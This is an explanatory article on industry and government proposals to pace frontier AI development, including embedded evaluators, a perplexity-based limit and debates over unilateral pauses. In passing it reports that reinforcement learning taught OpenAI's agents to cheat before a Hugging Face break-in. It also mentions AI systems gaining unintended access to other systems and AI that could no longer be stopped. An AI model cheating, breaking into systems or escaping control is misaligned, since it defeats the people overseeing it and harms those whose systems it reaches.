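Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, above all China.

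Only the first step binds Anthropic, which adopted it without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Anthropic agreed in October to assessment by METR. The commitment lets outsiders inspect the company but does not require it to slow down.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have government authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. METR can report a broken promise, but it cannot fine anyone.

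The voluntary step is part of Amodei's "race to the top", his idea that rivals copy a responsible practice once recruits, and sometimes customers and journalists, start to ask for it. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he insists that a race to the top does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that staying in the lead, which makes the method work better, also speeds up the whole field.

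### Quick agreement and a voluntary accord

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing development. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also supported the call within hours, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. None of these responses committed a company to a delay.

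On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The signatories promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that they promised to protect against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

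The accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. Amodei counts it as support for his first step because it recommends something similar to embedded evaluators. It gives his second step much less support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Trump used the same occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres.

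### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

An agreement to limit AI progress needs a way to measure that progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes perplexity as a common metric for limits on development.

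In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69. At 37 percent it would score 0.99. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives about that figure for GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own source code.

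A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power. If a company finds a training method that gets twice as much out of the same chips, its models' perplexity falls even though the amount of computing power stays the same. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy to make the proposal, because the scores it published showed competitors how far its pretraining had come.

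But those scores also show the metric's main weakness, which is that it barely reflects progress made after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining, when it taught its models to reason, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Reinforcement learning, which taught OpenAI's agents to cheat before the Hugging Face break-in, also happens after pretraining.

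The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Developers cut text into tokens differently, and a model that predicts longer pieces makes fewer but harder guesses, so its score per token looks worse even if the model is equally good. A comparison would also need a shared text that none of the companies had trained on, but OpenAI measured its scores on private code. Mowshowitz still wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, since even scores that can't be compared would show how fast each company is progressing.

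Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field would agree on common limits. The field has not yet done so, and OpenAI has so far only published its figures under the proposal.

### Five principles and a 14-day wait

Amodei's sequel, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier and lists what Anthropic is already doing. Parekh summarises both.

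| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Lets METR assess its models and practices |
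| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model can help improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Thresholds that block training or deployment without matching gains in safety | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models |

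The power to block internal training goes well beyond existing laws, which mostly require disclosure. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and says obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

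The wait is very short compared with his goal. Even if every wait delayed progress by a full 14 days, Anthropic would need 26 generations of models to gain one extra year, the low end of what he thought would make a large difference. Waits of 60 to 90 days would gain a year in four to six generations. The actual gain would be smaller in both cases because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

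The six-week delay to pretraining is a larger sacrifice. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He says no incident prompted it. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It is also moving over 100 technical staff to safety work, including some of the senior people who made its models more capable. This may slow the company more than the 14-day wait, because those researchers are no longer improving the next model.

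### Resignations and a lawsuit

Amodei's first essay came days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who remains at Anthropic and leads its alignment research, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

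David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because outsiders know OpenAI's tests largely through the reports he worked on.

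In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow them. His advice conflicts with the race to the top, which depends on careful people choosing the more careful employer. If they all leave, a company loses their labour and its most likely internal critics, but those who stay help to build the models that they fear. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that quitting and raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's case is some evidence for this, because public attention to AI risk surged after he left, though Amodei did not mention the resignation among his reasons.

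On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings are awkward for the defendants but don't establish that developing a model is an unfair practice. The suit could also lead executives to say less about the dangers they see.

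### Competition law, verification and China

Rivals that agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, which is meant to stop companies from dividing up a market or restricting supply. Amodei recognises that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would solve the problem. The White House accord is only voluntary, so it probably gives companies little protection if they go further and agree on limits.

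Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but it is harder to check whether the company obeys a 14-day ban on using it for research, because that use happens entirely inside the company. Embedded evaluators could examine records of what staff asked the model to do, but they would still have to judge unclear cases. For example, if a model finds a bug in the program that trains its successor, fixing it may make the successor both safer and more capable. A company under pressure would have good reason to call such work safety research.

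Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, and each 90-day wait delayed American companies by a full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a year. This is the worst case, because the waits would restrict only one kind of work and Chinese companies learn partly from American models. Amodei wants to slow China too, through tighter export controls, and supports three bills for that purpose. He wants to pursue cooperation on safety at the same time. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this is much less than an agreement to limit training, and China has little reason to accept a limit that preserves the American lead.

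### The cost of waiting

A slower pace would also delay the technology's benefits. This objection is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die because of even a one-year delay. But scientists would keep the models they already have, and a disaster could set medical research back by much more than a year. The objection is therefore stronger against a long general halt than against a wait of two or three months between models.

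### Whether the leaders want to freeze the race

Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that a company about to sell its shares should not decide how the industry is policed. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would also keep out new competitors.

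In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the cruder suspicion that the warnings are a trick to raise share prices or win favourable rules. Many leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and researchers with no product to sell are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

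That is good evidence that the fear is sincere. Karpf's objection still holds, though, because a sincere executive can prefer rules that suit his company. Amodei's proposals partly ease this concern. His law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups would be exempt, and it would let outsiders block Anthropic's own training.

### Critics who want a full stop

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's pacing plan is far too weak. In September he compared it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the sequel, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could stop its AI, so the 14-day waits would delay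 that point by 84 days in all.

Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want AI companies to stop now, whatever their rivals do, and want worried employees to resign and warn the public. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring a pause agreed by all governments, then a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he would rather a careful company reach powerful AI first and use its lead to make the system safe than leave the race.

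Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is in practice the same plan as a nationalist race for dominance. In both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that the bad side does not get there first. The objection is strong because every company in the race can think of itself as the careful one, and then all of them speed up.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company pause its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety and products, and invite other companies to join. If none do, it resumes the research. This limits what the company can lose. The company can also define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for everybody. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really pausing,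 and companies seldom act on such evidence.

In *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) opposes stopping. He argues that careful companies need a lead to take precautions, and that trailing companies would catch up during a pause and take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Even if he is right about that, it doesn't address Amodei's nearer-term fear of a botnet that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

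### What the companies released in the meantime

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped releasing models while their leaders discussed slowing down.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra, two smaller GPT-6 models, always-on agents |
| By late October | Claude Opus 5.5 | – |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Reported delays | At least six weeks before pretraining its next model, later full internal use of one frontier model, a pause in general releases of new frontier models | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest run, both in August |

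Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. The model set a record on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The company listed its shares later that month and announced a pause in releases on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security catch up with development. Anthropic plans to continue it until it has better classifiers against misuse. The company is giving something up, but its customers had just received a new model, so how much it loses will depend on how long the pause lasts.

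A pause in releases also does little to slow research. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI also has private models that are stronger than its released ones. The delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait are the measures aimed at development.

Both of OpenAI's reported delays began before Amodei's first essay. Since then, OpenAI has kept releasing models, published its perplexity scores and adopted safety requirements that it says could slow future releases. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also echoed the call for guardrails after the November essay. Anthropic must decide in January whether to start the training run it postponed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to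 address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei has said he will delay the run again if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security.
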